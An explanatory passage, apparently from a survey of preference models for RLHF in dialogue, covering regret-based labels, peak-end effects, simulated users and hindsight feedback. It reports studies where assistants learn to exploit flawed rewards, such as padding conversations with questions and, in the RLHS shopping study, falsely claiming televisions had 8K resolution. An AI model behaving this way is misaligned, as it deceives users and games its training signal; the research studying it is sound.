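Summed reward favours segment 2 with probability σ(2 − 1) = 0.73. Regret favours segment 1 with probability σ(2 − 0) = 0.88.

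The two models agree in one case that matters for dialogue, when two dialogues start from the same situation and both have finished. Their start values are then equal and their end values are 0, so the difference in regret is the difference in return. The models disagree when judges see only parts of dialogues, or when one assistant had an easier user than the other.

The regret also depends on luck, because users can respond differently to the same choice by the assistant. In the hotel example, the action values were 5 for asking about parking and 4 for offering a room straight away. Suppose asking about parking is the best reply available, so the start value is 5. If the assistant offers the room and the user accepts, the formula gives a regret of 5 − (−1 + 9) = −3. If the user leaves, it gives 5 − (−1 − 11) = 17.

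To remove the luck, Knox and colleagues define the regret of a choice as the start value minus the action value, which here is 5 − 4 = 1 whatever the user does. This is also the average of −3 and 17 when four users in five accept. This definition suits people who judge decisions, while the version that includes luck suits people who judge outcomes. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, and that training or screen layout can influence which they do.

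### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues built a simple game to find out which model fits people better. In the game, a van drives around a 10-by-10 map. It earns 50 points for reaching the destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either one ends the game. Each move takes away 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Some squares also have a coin that adds 1 point or a roadblock that subtracts 1.

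The team recruited subjects on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They described the rewards as money, told subjects that the aim was to make as much as possible, and let them practise driving. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips, and could answer "same" or "can't tell". The team dropped the "can't tell" answers and all data from subjects who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

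Because the researchers knew the rewards, they could calculate the partial return and the regret of every clip. They had to fit only one number per model, the scale of the rewards, which has the same effect as the temperature. They fitted it on nine-tenths of the data and tested the model on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had been used for testing.

| Prediction | Test loss |
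|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret's loss was 0.12 lower than guessing's, and partial return's was 0.07 lower. Regret's loss of 0.57 is still high. It corresponds to giving the subjects' actual answers a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return's loss of 0.62. The losses are high partly because subjects sometimes answered "same", and no prediction can get below 0.69 on those answers.

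A second analysis tested more directly whether anything outside a clip's rewards matters. The team looked separately at pairs whose partial returns differed by exactly 1 point and by exactly 2. Within each group, subjects still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. This tendency should not have appeared if only the rewards inside the clips had counted.

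The team also hid the rewards and tried to recover them from the human preferences. With roughly 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-perfect driving more often than the partial return model. With 180 or more, both models always led to near-perfect driving. However, the partial return model needed a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected purely to improve its results. Without that batch, it led to worse driving than moving the van at random.

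It is unclear how much of this carries over to dialogue. The subjects had learned what everything was worth in dollars, so the experiment tests how people combine rewards they already know. Nobody tells people judging dialogues what a clarifying question is worth, and they may not think of each turn as having a reward. The map also shows how far the van is from its destination, and the van always goes where the driver sends it, whereas someone reading half a conversation has to guess what the user will do next.

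The clips also made the difference between the models easier to see. They lasted three moves at most and usually stopped before the van had arrived anywhere, so the end values mattered a great deal. End values would matter much less for judges who compare finished dialogues. However, the team deliberately made the best route hard to work out, which works against a model that assumes people can recognise good decisions.

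To use regret for dialogue, a developer would also need the value of the best possible continuation of every conversation, while partial return requires only the rewards. Nobody can calculate that value exactly, and estimates would introduce their own errors.

### Getting people to judge by a chosen rule

A developer could also keep the simpler formula and try to get judges to follow it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways of doing this with the delivery game.

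In the first experiment, they displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, without telling subjects to use it. This was a proof of concept, since a developer who could calculate these numbers wouldn't need to ask anyone. In the second experiment, they taught subjects to work out one of the two quantities, gave them practice with feedback, and then asked which clip had more of it. They called partial return the "score so far" and replaced regret with the "biggest possible final score", which ranks clips with the same starting point in the same order. They then repeated the training but tested subjects on a new game with a spaceship and different rewards. In the third experiment, they changed only the question they asked subjects.

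The table gives the share of answers that matched each of two rules, one that always picks the clip with the higher partial return and one that always picks the clip with the lower regret.

| Intervention | Target | Control group | After intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teach the quantity | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
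| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Teach it, then test on a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing or teaching the quantity worked for both models, but only the training in partial return carried over to the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret training tired people. Those subjects found it harder to concentrate (2.4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, against 1.2) and thought they were worse at the calculation. The control group was also already at 73%, which left less room to improve.

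The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead moved answers about ten points towards partial return, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no clear difference.

The team also tried rewording in a version of the game where tunnels send the van to a random place, so that good decisions can turn out badly. They again used "better decision-making" to favour the regret model, and asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to favour a model that counts luck. Agreement with the luck-based model rose only from 67.8% to 69.4%, and agreement with the regret model fell from 65.9% to 61.2%. Neither change was statistically significant. By a different measure, the loss, the question meant to favour the luck-based model moved people significantly towards regret. It seems hard to predict the effect of a new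 wording without testing it.

In all four rows where the two models are compared, regret matched 7 to 15 percentage points more of the untrained control subjects' answers than partial return did. This supports the 2022 result with new subjects, although the game was nearly the same. People who had learned to use partial return also agreed with it less. Asked how often they agreed that the clip with the higher score so far was better, they averaged 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for the regret rule.

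The first experiment had about 40 subjects per group, but the other results come from nine or ten people per group, who each answered about 50 questions. The significance tests treat these answers as independent, so they probably overstate how certain the effects are. The comprehension test also excluded 33 of the 60 people in the rewording experiment.

Closer agreement between people's answers and a formula didn't always produce better rewards. When the team fitted summed rewards to the answers of people trained to judge by partial return, the van often drove badly. The team thought this was partly because the clips rarely showed one van finishing before the other. Adding 50 artificial comparisons in which one van finished first helped.

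Developers who collect comparisons of dialogues should still word the question carefully. "Which conversation went better?" and "Which assistant made better choices?" may well get different answers about the same pair, especially when a user was unreasonable. People also sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will train an AI system, according to evidence cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues.

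### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret, developers who assume summed reward have been fitting the wrong model, yet their systems often work well. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation.

The explanation uses advantages, as SWEET-RL does, but measures them against the best possible policy instead of the current one. In the hotel example, asking about parking has an advantage of 0 and offering the room has an advantage of −1. With luck removed, the regret of a segment is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. Both preference models therefore have the same form:

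$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t g^1_t - \sum_t g^2_t\Big)$$

The g that best fits people's labels is the reward of each turn if they judge by summed reward, and the advantage of each turn if they judge by regret. The training procedure is the same in both cases, so a developer who assumes summed reward when people judge by regret will mistake the learned advantages for rewards.

With perfectly fitted advantages, this does no harm. The best reply always scores 0 and every other reply scores less, so the highest total an assistant can reach from any point is also 0. It reaches that total by giving the best reply every time, as it would with the true rewards. The discount factor doesn't matter, because the highest total is 0 at any discount. Learning is also easier, since each score already includes a reply's long-term effects. On 100 small maps, a standard learning algorithm needed less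 experience with fitted advantages than with the true rewards.

Fitted advantages are never perfect, however, and comparisons of equally long segments can't show where zero should be. If every score is 0.3 too high, the best reply on each turn earns 0.3 instead of 0, so an assistant that maximizes its total score gains by prolonging the conversation. If every score is 0.3 too low, it gains by ending the conversation early. An assistant that picks the highest-scoring reply on each turn avoids the problem, because shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change which reply scores highest.

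Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the scores on 90 small maps, with artificial labels that followed regret. Performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which approach would do better from whether the van could earn a positive total by driving in a circle and whether the best policy was to finish. They also found a partial remedy. Extending some training segments past the end of the game with steps worth 0 moved the best score in each situation closer to 0, though not all the way.

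The argument also helps explain how developers train chatbots. The usual method treats each reply as a separate decision and ignores everything after it, as if γ were 0. This is right if the scores are advantages, since a good clarifying question already has a high score. If the scores are instead rewards, the code is the same but the method is hard to defend, because an assistant that maximized only immediate reward would gain nothing by asking a clarifying question.

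Problems are more likely when a developer adds up a direct reward model's scores over a conversation. Scores that work well for choosing the next reply can have an arbitrary zero point, in which case their sum rewards or punishes length. Knox and colleagues warn against relying on the summed-reward assumption because their fitted scores were often biased for or against finishing. Their experiments all used simple maps and artificial labels, though, so the application to chatbots has been argued but not yet demonstrated.

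### The moments people remember

Regret adds two values to the sum, but it still weights every turn equally. Psychologists have found that people remembering an experience give some moments more weight than others. *From Experience to Memory* describes a 1993 study in which people moved a slider to show how they felt during short film clips and rated each clip afterwards. The best predictor of the later rating was a weighted average of the most extreme moment and the final moments, a pattern known as the peak–end rule.

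*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes a related experiment in which people held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. When later asked which trial to repeat, most chose the longer one. If every painful second has a negative reward, summing rewards can't explain this choice, because the longer trial includes all the pain of the shorter one and then adds more. The peak–end rule can explain it, because the longer trial ends less painfully.

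The same rule puts the earlier dialogue A (rewards of 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1) ahead of B (0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1), even after six turns of filler worth 0.1 each give B the higher sum. With peak and end weighted equally, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.35, however much of this filler the assistant adds to B.

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined the results of many studies in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* and found that the effect was large, and stronger than the effects of an experience's length, beginning or lowest point. The effect also appears with mental work. *Mental effort and discomfort* reports that the average, peak and end of a demanding task each helped to predict how much effort people remembered, while the total did not.

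Most of this evidence comes from experiences that provoke strong feelings, which booking a hotel usually doesn't. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reports that, in surveys in three countries, people's ratings of an ordinary day depended mainly on the time-weighted average of their feelings and hardly at all on how the day ended. The influence of peaks and ends on memory also weakens after some weeks, but that matters little for a judge who has just read two transcripts. The question people are asked matters here too, as it did in the delivery game. Back (2025) reports that peak and end effects in ratings of well-being depend on whether people answer a general question or a more specific one.

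A few studies have looked at conversations directly. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers chat with one of four chatbots. The workers marked each of the chatbot's six replies as it arrived, then rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5. Marks on later replies generally predicted the final rating more strongly than marks on earlier ones. The estimates for individual turns are rough because there were only about 70 conversations per chatbot.

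*Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) found something similar in dialogues where a system makes recommendations. A successful suggestion in the last turn affected the overall impression more than earlier turns did. Users could simply remember the last turn better, but the last suggestion is also the one they leave with, so that turn may have a larger reward without any extra weight in the sum.

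*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found a different pattern. It compared the change in people's happiness over a chat with how positive each of their messages was relative to their first response to the topic. The first of these differences had the largest coefficient (2.20), followed by the last (0.97). The average of those in between had a coefficient of 0.55, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Happiness after a chat isn't the same as a judgement of the chatbot, so this is only indirect evidence about preferences.

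These studies suggest that turns don't count equally, but their results differ on which count most. Neither ordinary discounting nor the backward discounting of the simulated myopic annotator can give both ends of a dialogue more weight than the middle. A developer with ratings of both single turns and whole dialogues could estimate a separate weight for each position, as Smith and colleagues did, instead of guessing γ.

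Smith and colleagues also compared judgements of turns with judgements of whole conversations. They used two chatbots, one trained only on Reddit posts and one with extra training on dialogue. When workers chose between the two chatbots' replies at every turn, the chatbot with extra training won more turns in 93% of conversations. When workers read two complete conversations and said whom they would rather talk to, they chose that chatbot 70% of the time. When workers were asked which chatbot sounded more human, it won more turns in 93% of conversations, and workers who read complete conversations chose it 54% of the time.

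A simple count of turns won would therefore have exaggerated the preference between whole conversations. But the workers who chose turn by turn were taking part in the conversation, where a reply that makes no sense is hard to miss, while the others were reading someone else's conversation. For two chatbots that differed mainly in the length of their replies, the two methods gave similar results, 74% and 77%.

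### Learning the weights from the comparisons

Instead of choosing weights in advance, a developer can learn them together with the rewards. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replace the plain sum with a weighted one:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t w^1_t r^1_t - \sum_t w^2_t r^2_t\Big)$$

The reward r of each moment can depend on everything that has happened so far, and its weight w can depend on the whole segment, including what happens later. In a dialogue, a wrong date could then count for little if the assistant soon corrected it, but for a lot if it led to a wrong booking. If every weight equals 1 and rewards depend only on the present, the formula becomes the standard one. In the network that Kim and colleagues built, the weights of a segment add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average and a segment doesn't score higher just because it is longer.

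They tested the method on simulated robots. The researchers themselves compared between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips for each task, and trained the robots on the fitted rewards. These are average scores for three groups of tasks, where higher is better:

| Tasks | Equal weights, present only | Equal weights, with history | Preference Transformer | Programmed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
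| Walking and hopping | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The improvement is large in the mazes and small for the robot arm. In the two maze clips that Kim and colleagues show, the weights jump at moments a person would also notice, such as when the four-legged robot turns towards the goal or flips over. The method also taught a one-legged robot to do double backflips from 300 comparisons. A reward based only on the present couldn't teach this, presumably because it couldn't count rotations.

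The table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the weights, because the version with history and equal weights used an older type of network, which may account for part of the difference. Kim and colleagues also found that their own judgements often disagreed with an artificial judge that added up the programmed rewards. In their example, the artificial judge didn't account for the direction the robot was heading. Regret would explain that disagreement equally well, because a robot that faces the goal has a better end value. Kim and colleagues suggest combining the two ideas.

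Kim and colleagues did not test the method on conversations. A direct reward model built from a language model reads the whole conversation with the same general type of network as their method, so it can learn to weight turns unequally without special design. However, it doesn't list the weights. If the method's weights proved as sensible for dialogue as they look in the mazes, a developer could use them to find the turn that decided a comparison.

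## Comparing conversations that are not finished

Raters often have to choose between two replies before anyone knows how the conversation will turn out. Suppose a user asks for a good hotel near the station, in a city with two stations. The assistant could guess which station she means and recommend a hotel, or it could ask her. The recommendation looks more helpful at that moment, but it's useless if the guess was wrong. The question helps only if the assistant makes good use of her answer.

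Suppose the direct answer has a reward of 0.6 and a later value of 0.2, meaning that the remaining turns will earn 0.2 on average. The clarifying question has a reward of 0.1 and a later value of 0.9. The developer can handle the remaining turns in three ways.

Raters can ignore later turns and judge only the reply in front of them, in which case they choose the direct answer with probability σ(0.6 − 0.1) = 0.62. They can also guess what will follow. If they guess correctly, the totals are 0.8 for the direct answer and 1.0 for the other reply, and the probability of choosing the direct answer falls to σ(0.8 − 1.0) = 0.45. The third option is to continue both conversations, with a real or simulated user, and judge the results. A single continuation can mislead because some users do mean the station that the assistant guessed, so the developer needs several to get close to the averages.

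Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that ordinary labelling favours complete answers that assume too much, because raters find it hard to judge a question without seeing what follows. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, distinguish tests on a fixed transcript from interactive tests, where a reply affects what the user reveals next. Scores from a fixed transcript can't reflect the information a question would bring out.

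### Adding what the rater expects

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a formula for raters who guess. They score a segment by its bootstrapped return, which is the sum of the rewards seen so far plus the return the rater expects afterwards:

$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V(s_T)$$

Here s_T is the situation when the segment stops after T turns, and V is the rater's estimate of the total reward from the rest of the conversation. The probability of preferring segment 1 is σ(B₁ − B₂), which gives the 0.45 above. The formula does not discount later turns. A rater who did would multiply 0.2 and 0.9 by γ, and would be indifferent between the two replies at γ = 0.71.

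Regret also accounts for the end of a segment, but it uses the value under the best possible policy. V, by contrast, can be wrong because the rater may expect users to be more patient than they are, or the assistant to be less competent than it is.

Marklund and Van Roy derive the formula by assuming that some reward function describes which long-run futures the rater prefers, and that the rater prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. Under these assumptions, if a set of rewards and values reproduces all the rater's preferences between segments, the rewards must express the rater's real goals, even if the imagined future is quite unrealistic.

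### Separating goals from beliefs

Suppose a second rater agrees with the first about both rewards but believes that most users leave when an assistant answers with a question. She puts the question's later value at 0.3, so its total is 0.4 and she chooses the direct answer 60% of the time. If the developer fits one score per reply, the question scores 0.2 higher than the answer for the first rater and 0.4 lower for the second. The raters disagree only about how users behave, but these scores make it look as if they want different things.

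The remedy is to fit the rewards and the expected values as two separate functions, using the usual cross-entropy loss. The data can separate them because a turn's reward counts in every segment that contains the turn, while a situation's expected value counts only in segments that stop there. When both raters compare finished conversations, no future rewards remain, so their choices depend only on the rewards in those conversations. Comparisons of the same conversations cut short then show what each rater expected. Comparisons of single replies to the same message can't separate the two functions, because they show only the difference between the replies' totals of reward and expected value.

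Once the developer has separated the rewards from the raters' forecasts, they can keep the rewards and discard the forecasts. For the hotel question, both raters' choices would give rewards of 0.6 and 0.1, and the developer could use records of real conversations to measure how many users leave after a question. If the developer fits regret instead, the raters' beliefs about users need to be correct.

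Marklund and Van Roy tested the separation on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated raters. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed the robot could leave through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The raters compared trajectories of three squares each, and fitting recovered the same rewards from both raters' choices. It took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where the goal is worth 1. Learning was slower when expected values were large, and faster when both trajectories ended on the same square, because the expected values then cancelled.

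As with the earlier simulated judges, the experiment doesn't show that people judge this way. It also needed a discouraging amount of data for such a small map, although a language model could share what it learns between similar conversations. The formula is still a safe choice if raters ignore the future, because the fitted values would then be zero, leaving ordinary summed reward.

Treating expected value as reward can do serious harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call this confusing means with ends. In the hotel example, a developer who fits summed reward to single replies may give the question a score of 1.0, most of which belongs to later turns. An assistant that adds up these scores over a conversation can earn 1.0 repeatedly by asking more questions. This is worse than mistaking an advantage for a reward, because a perfectly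 fitted advantage is never above zero and so can't reward repetition.

Even a small error can lead to bad behaviour. Suppose an assistant can reach a goal with a reward of 100 about once every 100 steps, by passing through an intermediate state with a reward of −1. Pursuing the goal earns about 1 per step. If the fitted reward wrongly gives the intermediate state 5, the assistant maximises its fitted reward by staying there, although the true reward is −1 per step. Marklund and colleagues prove that in a three-state example of this kind, even slight confusion leads to the worst possible behaviour if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. They expect the problem in more complex environments too, but have no general theorem for those.

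### Playing out the conversation before labelling

Zhang and colleagues avoid the guessing by simulating the next exchange. They used real Google searches for which several people had recorded answers, often different ones because the search was ambiguous. Each recorded answer stands for a user who meant that interpretation. The procedure for labelling has four steps:

1. A language model writes six possible clarifying questions.
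2. A second model plays each user and answers the question according to what that user meant.
3. A third model uses the reply to answer the original search.
4. The question that leads the most users to their intended answer ranks highest.

The team then trained the question-writing model on pairs of better and worse questions. For comparison, they ranked the same questions with an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how well the final answers match the intended ones over 1,960 test searches. All three systems ask a question every time.

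| How the questions were ranked | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking, only imitation of examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Reward model for single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Simulated outcome | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Simulated outcomes beat the reward model by 4 to 6 points. Some of this gain probably comes from specialisation, since the outcome labels used the same kind of search and the same answer matching as the test, while the reward model was trained on general conversations. How the outcome was scored also mattered. When the team ranked questions by how probable the right answer became, instead of by whether the model gave it, Llama 2 scored 27.2, slightly below the reward model's result.

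Deciding when to ask was harder. A second set-up compared a direct answer with the questions and preferred the direct answer in every tie, to discourage needless questions. The resulting Llama 2 system asked 56% of the time and scored 24.3, while asking equally often at random scored 23.4. People had supplied the recorded answers, but no person judged any of these conversations. The labels came from answer matching, and models played the users, with GPT-4 in that role for the final test.

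Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, apply the same idea to longer tasks. They score a reply by the average quality of the complete conversations that could follow it:

$$\text{MR}(\text{reply}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future turns}}\big[R^*(\text{whole conversation})\big]$$

The reward R* is the sum of task success and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. Individual turns have no separate rewards. GPT-4o-mini simulates a user with a hidden goal, and the simulation stops after a fixed number of further turns to save computation.

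In one of their examples, which closely resembles the hotel case, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words, without giving details. One reply provides code based on several wrong assumptions, and the other asks for the details. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on immediate task success, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the simulation ran two or three turns ahead, the question scored much higher.

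Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on these scores and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. With their online preference method, accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11% to 13%. On document editing, they also trained models on immediate rewards, including one with the same components as R*, but training on scores from simulated future turns worked better. Simulating two further turns balanced quality and cost well.

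In a user study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants, over at least eight turns. Compared with the original Llama model, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. This is good evidence that the complete method helps real users. It doesn't isolate the benefit of looking ahead, because nobody in the study used an assistant trained on immediate rewards.

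### Feedback given in hindsight

Another drawback of letting raters guess is that the assistant can influence the guess. Suppose the direct answer falsely assures the user that the hotel is close to both stations, and the rater's estimate of its later value rises from 0.2 to 0.7. Its total becomes 1.3, and the rater now chooses the direct answer over the question 57% of the time, although the user is no better off. Training on such labels teaches the assistant to give false assurances.

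*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a shopping assistant. The assistant could see the features of three products, and a simulated customer had to ask about them before deciding what to buy. The customer's utility was −1 for a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, either right after the decision or after learning whether the product met the requirement. The team collected 10,000 training comparisons per task.

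With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and utility rose together. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claims, so the assistant can't improve its score by raising false hopes. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, as long as the assistant's words don't affect it.

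Two hundred people then tried assistants trained in these two ways:

| | Immediate feedback | Feedback in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Regret here has its everyday meaning, and the team measured it by whether buyers chose to keep or return the product. The difference is large, and people's first ratings would not have shown it at all. But people judged only the finished assistants, and a language model produced all the training labels. Hindsight is also unusually easy in the shop, because a table of product features settles whether the purchase was a mistake. The consequences of career advice would be much harder to simulate.

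### Expected return as a reward model

Simulating several futures for every reply takes a lot of compute, so a developer can instead train a model to predict the average result of those futures. Like a direct reward model, it gives each reply a single number, which here is the reply's action value Q under the current policy. This method combines summed rewards with direct reward modeling, because the developer adds up rewards to create the training targets and then uses the trained model to score single replies.

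Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, build a training method on this. They deploy the assistant, record complete conversations, and calculate the discounted return from each turn onwards. For the original three-turn hotel dialogue, with rewards of −1, −1 and 9 and γ = 0.9, the returns are 5.39, 7.1 and 9. They fit a reward model to these returns, then use standard software to train the assistant on single replies, with the model's scores as rewards. They then deploy the improved assistant and repeat the process.

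Improving a policy one reply at a time provably improves whole conversations, provided that the estimates of expected return are exact. Suppose that in every situation, the new policy's reply has at least as high an expected return as the old policy's when the old policy writes all later replies. Then using the new policy for one turn can't lower the expected return. Neither can using it for the next turn, and so on until it handles the whole conversation.

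Each score already includes the later turns, so adding the scores up would count those turns more than once. Without discounting, the targets for the hotel dialogue are 7, 8 and 9, which sum to 24, but the dialogue's return is 7.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on six negotiation games between two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one of which they trained. They collected 400 conversations in each of four rounds. The table gives average discounted returns on new negotiations. The middle column comes from training each turn separately with γ = 0.

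| Game | Before training | Future ignored | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing objects | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Project alliance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

With three runs per method, only the leads in dividing objects and the project alliance are clearly larger than the random variation. Most of the improvement in selling an item came without looking ahead. Formulas calculated the rewards from the final deals, so no person or language model judged the results.

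### Dependence on the simulated user and the assistant

An expected return always depends on a particular policy. If the assistant handles the user's answer badly, the clarifying question's later value might be 0.6 instead of 0.9. Its total would then be 0.7, and the direct answer would be the better choice. The labels of Zhang and colleagues likewise depend on the model that answered the search in step 3. Training the assistant changes the policy and makes old estimates out of date, so Jiang and colleagues collect new conversations every round.

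Their estimates are also reliable only for the kinds of reply the assistant already gives. An assistant that never asks questions produces no data on the value of asking them. Jiang and colleagues suggest varying the assistant's tone and style at random while collecting data, but the returns then come from a different policy and need a correction.

The simulated user is a bigger worry. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely frustrated or ambiguous, so assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. According to *UserProxyBench* (2026), simulated users sometimes give details such as a phone number before the assistant asks. This makes a clarifying question look pointless, but a user who patiently answers every question makes it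 look too valuable, so the bias could go either way. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an assistant's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user.

These errors carry over to the trained assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant that differed only in the simulated user. One simulated user was an ordinary language model told to play a user, and another, more realistic one had learned from real users' messages. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model beat the untrained assistant 51% of the time, which is no better than chance, although its scores had risen in training. The assistant trained with the model of real users won 58%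 of the time. In automatic tests, a larger simulator helped only if it had learned from real users.

CollabLLM was trained with a role-playing user and real people still liked it, so role-play can sometimes be useful. But the people who tested it were all writing documents, a task included in its training. Suh and colleagues trained for open-ended conversation, where users are harder to imitate.

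Making the simulated user less helpful doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted each sentence of a simulated customer's replies with 40% probability before the assistant saw them. On shop tasks, the deletions lowered the success rate of an assistant trained with clear users from 53.9% to 41.2%. An assistant trained with the deletions did no better, at 39.2%. On booking tasks, prompting the assistant to expect missing information made it ask questions five times as often after a deletion but barely changed its success rate.

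Better estimates of each turn's value seemed to help more. Bao and colleagues had the assistant note what it needed and what was missing before each turn, then compared the later returns of turns that had matching notes but came from different conversations. This separates the effect of a reply from the effect of losing a sentence by chance. With the deletions, a smaller assistant's success on the booking tasks rose from 72.0% to 76.8%. The gain is tentative because three runs of one set-up in the same project differed by up to 6.1 points.

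## Settling what comparisons leave undetermined

Two sets of turn rewards can produce the same preference probabilities for all the pairs of dialogues in a data set and still favour different behaviour. More comparisons of the same kind won't show which set is right.

Knox and colleagues treat the problem as one of identifiability. They suppose that a preference model labels every possible pair of segments of a given length, infinitely many times, using rewards and a discount factor that the developer can't see. The model is identifiable if every combination of rewards and discount factor that best fits these labels has the same optimal policies as the hidden combination. The numbers themselves may differ. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which replies are optimal.

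### Adding a constant to every turn

Adding 1 to the reward for every turn of dialogues A and B raises their returns from 1.9 and 1.4 to 5.9 and 5.4. The gap is still 0.5, so under the exponential link the probability that A is preferred stays at 0.622. Adding a constant c to every turn's reward raises each return by c times the number of turns, and these increases cancel in the difference whenever the two dialogues have the same length.

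Adding a constant to every turn's reward can still change the assistant's behaviour. The three-turn hotel dialogue had a return of 7, and the version with a wasted turn had 6. Adding 2 to every turn's reward changes these returns to 13 and 14. A wasted turn now raises the return by 1 instead of lowering it by 1, so without a limit on turns, the assistant maximises its return by never making the booking. Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments. They suspect that it partly explains why researchers so often force all episodes to the same length, which prevents the constant from affecting behaviour.

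There are two exceptions. One is the identity link, under which adding 1 to every turn moves A's probability from 0.576 to 0.522, because the returns change from 1.9 and 1.4 to 5.9 and 5.4, and their ratio is closer to 1. Comparisons that follow this link therefore carry information about the constant. They don't determine the scale of the rewards, but the scale doesn't matter for behaviour. The zero point that a developer finds this way is only as reliable as the assumption that judges compare returns by their ratio.

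The other exception arises when the dialogues differ in length. If B has a fifth turn with a reward of 0, its return is still 1.4, and the exponential link still gives A a probability of 0.622. Adding 1 to every turn's reward then raises B's return to 6.4 and A's to 5.9, so A's probability falls to 0.378. If judges choose A about 62% of the time, that supports the original rewards, while a rate of about 38% supports the shifted ones.

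If rewards are averaged over turns instead of summed, comparisons between dialogues can't determine a constant added to every turn's reward, because it cancels even when the dialogues differ in length. A developer who averages rewards to avoid favouring long dialogues will have to decide separately whether another turn is worth the user's time.

### Risk, and why errors are useful

Knox and colleagues illustrate a different gap with a gamble. A safe choice earns 0, and a risky choice has even odds of losing 10 or winning some other amount. If the win is worth 11, the gamble earns 0.5 on average and is the better choice, but if the win is worth 9, it loses 0.5 on average and is the worse one. In both cases, a judge who compares only outcomes and makes no mistakes prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss. The labels are therefore identical, and no one can tell from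 them whether to gamble.

An assistant faces the same choice when it doesn't know which of two stations a hotel guest means. Comparisons of finished conversations may rank a lucky guess above a clarifying question and the question above a wrong guess, but that ranking alone doesn't show whether guessing is worth the risk.

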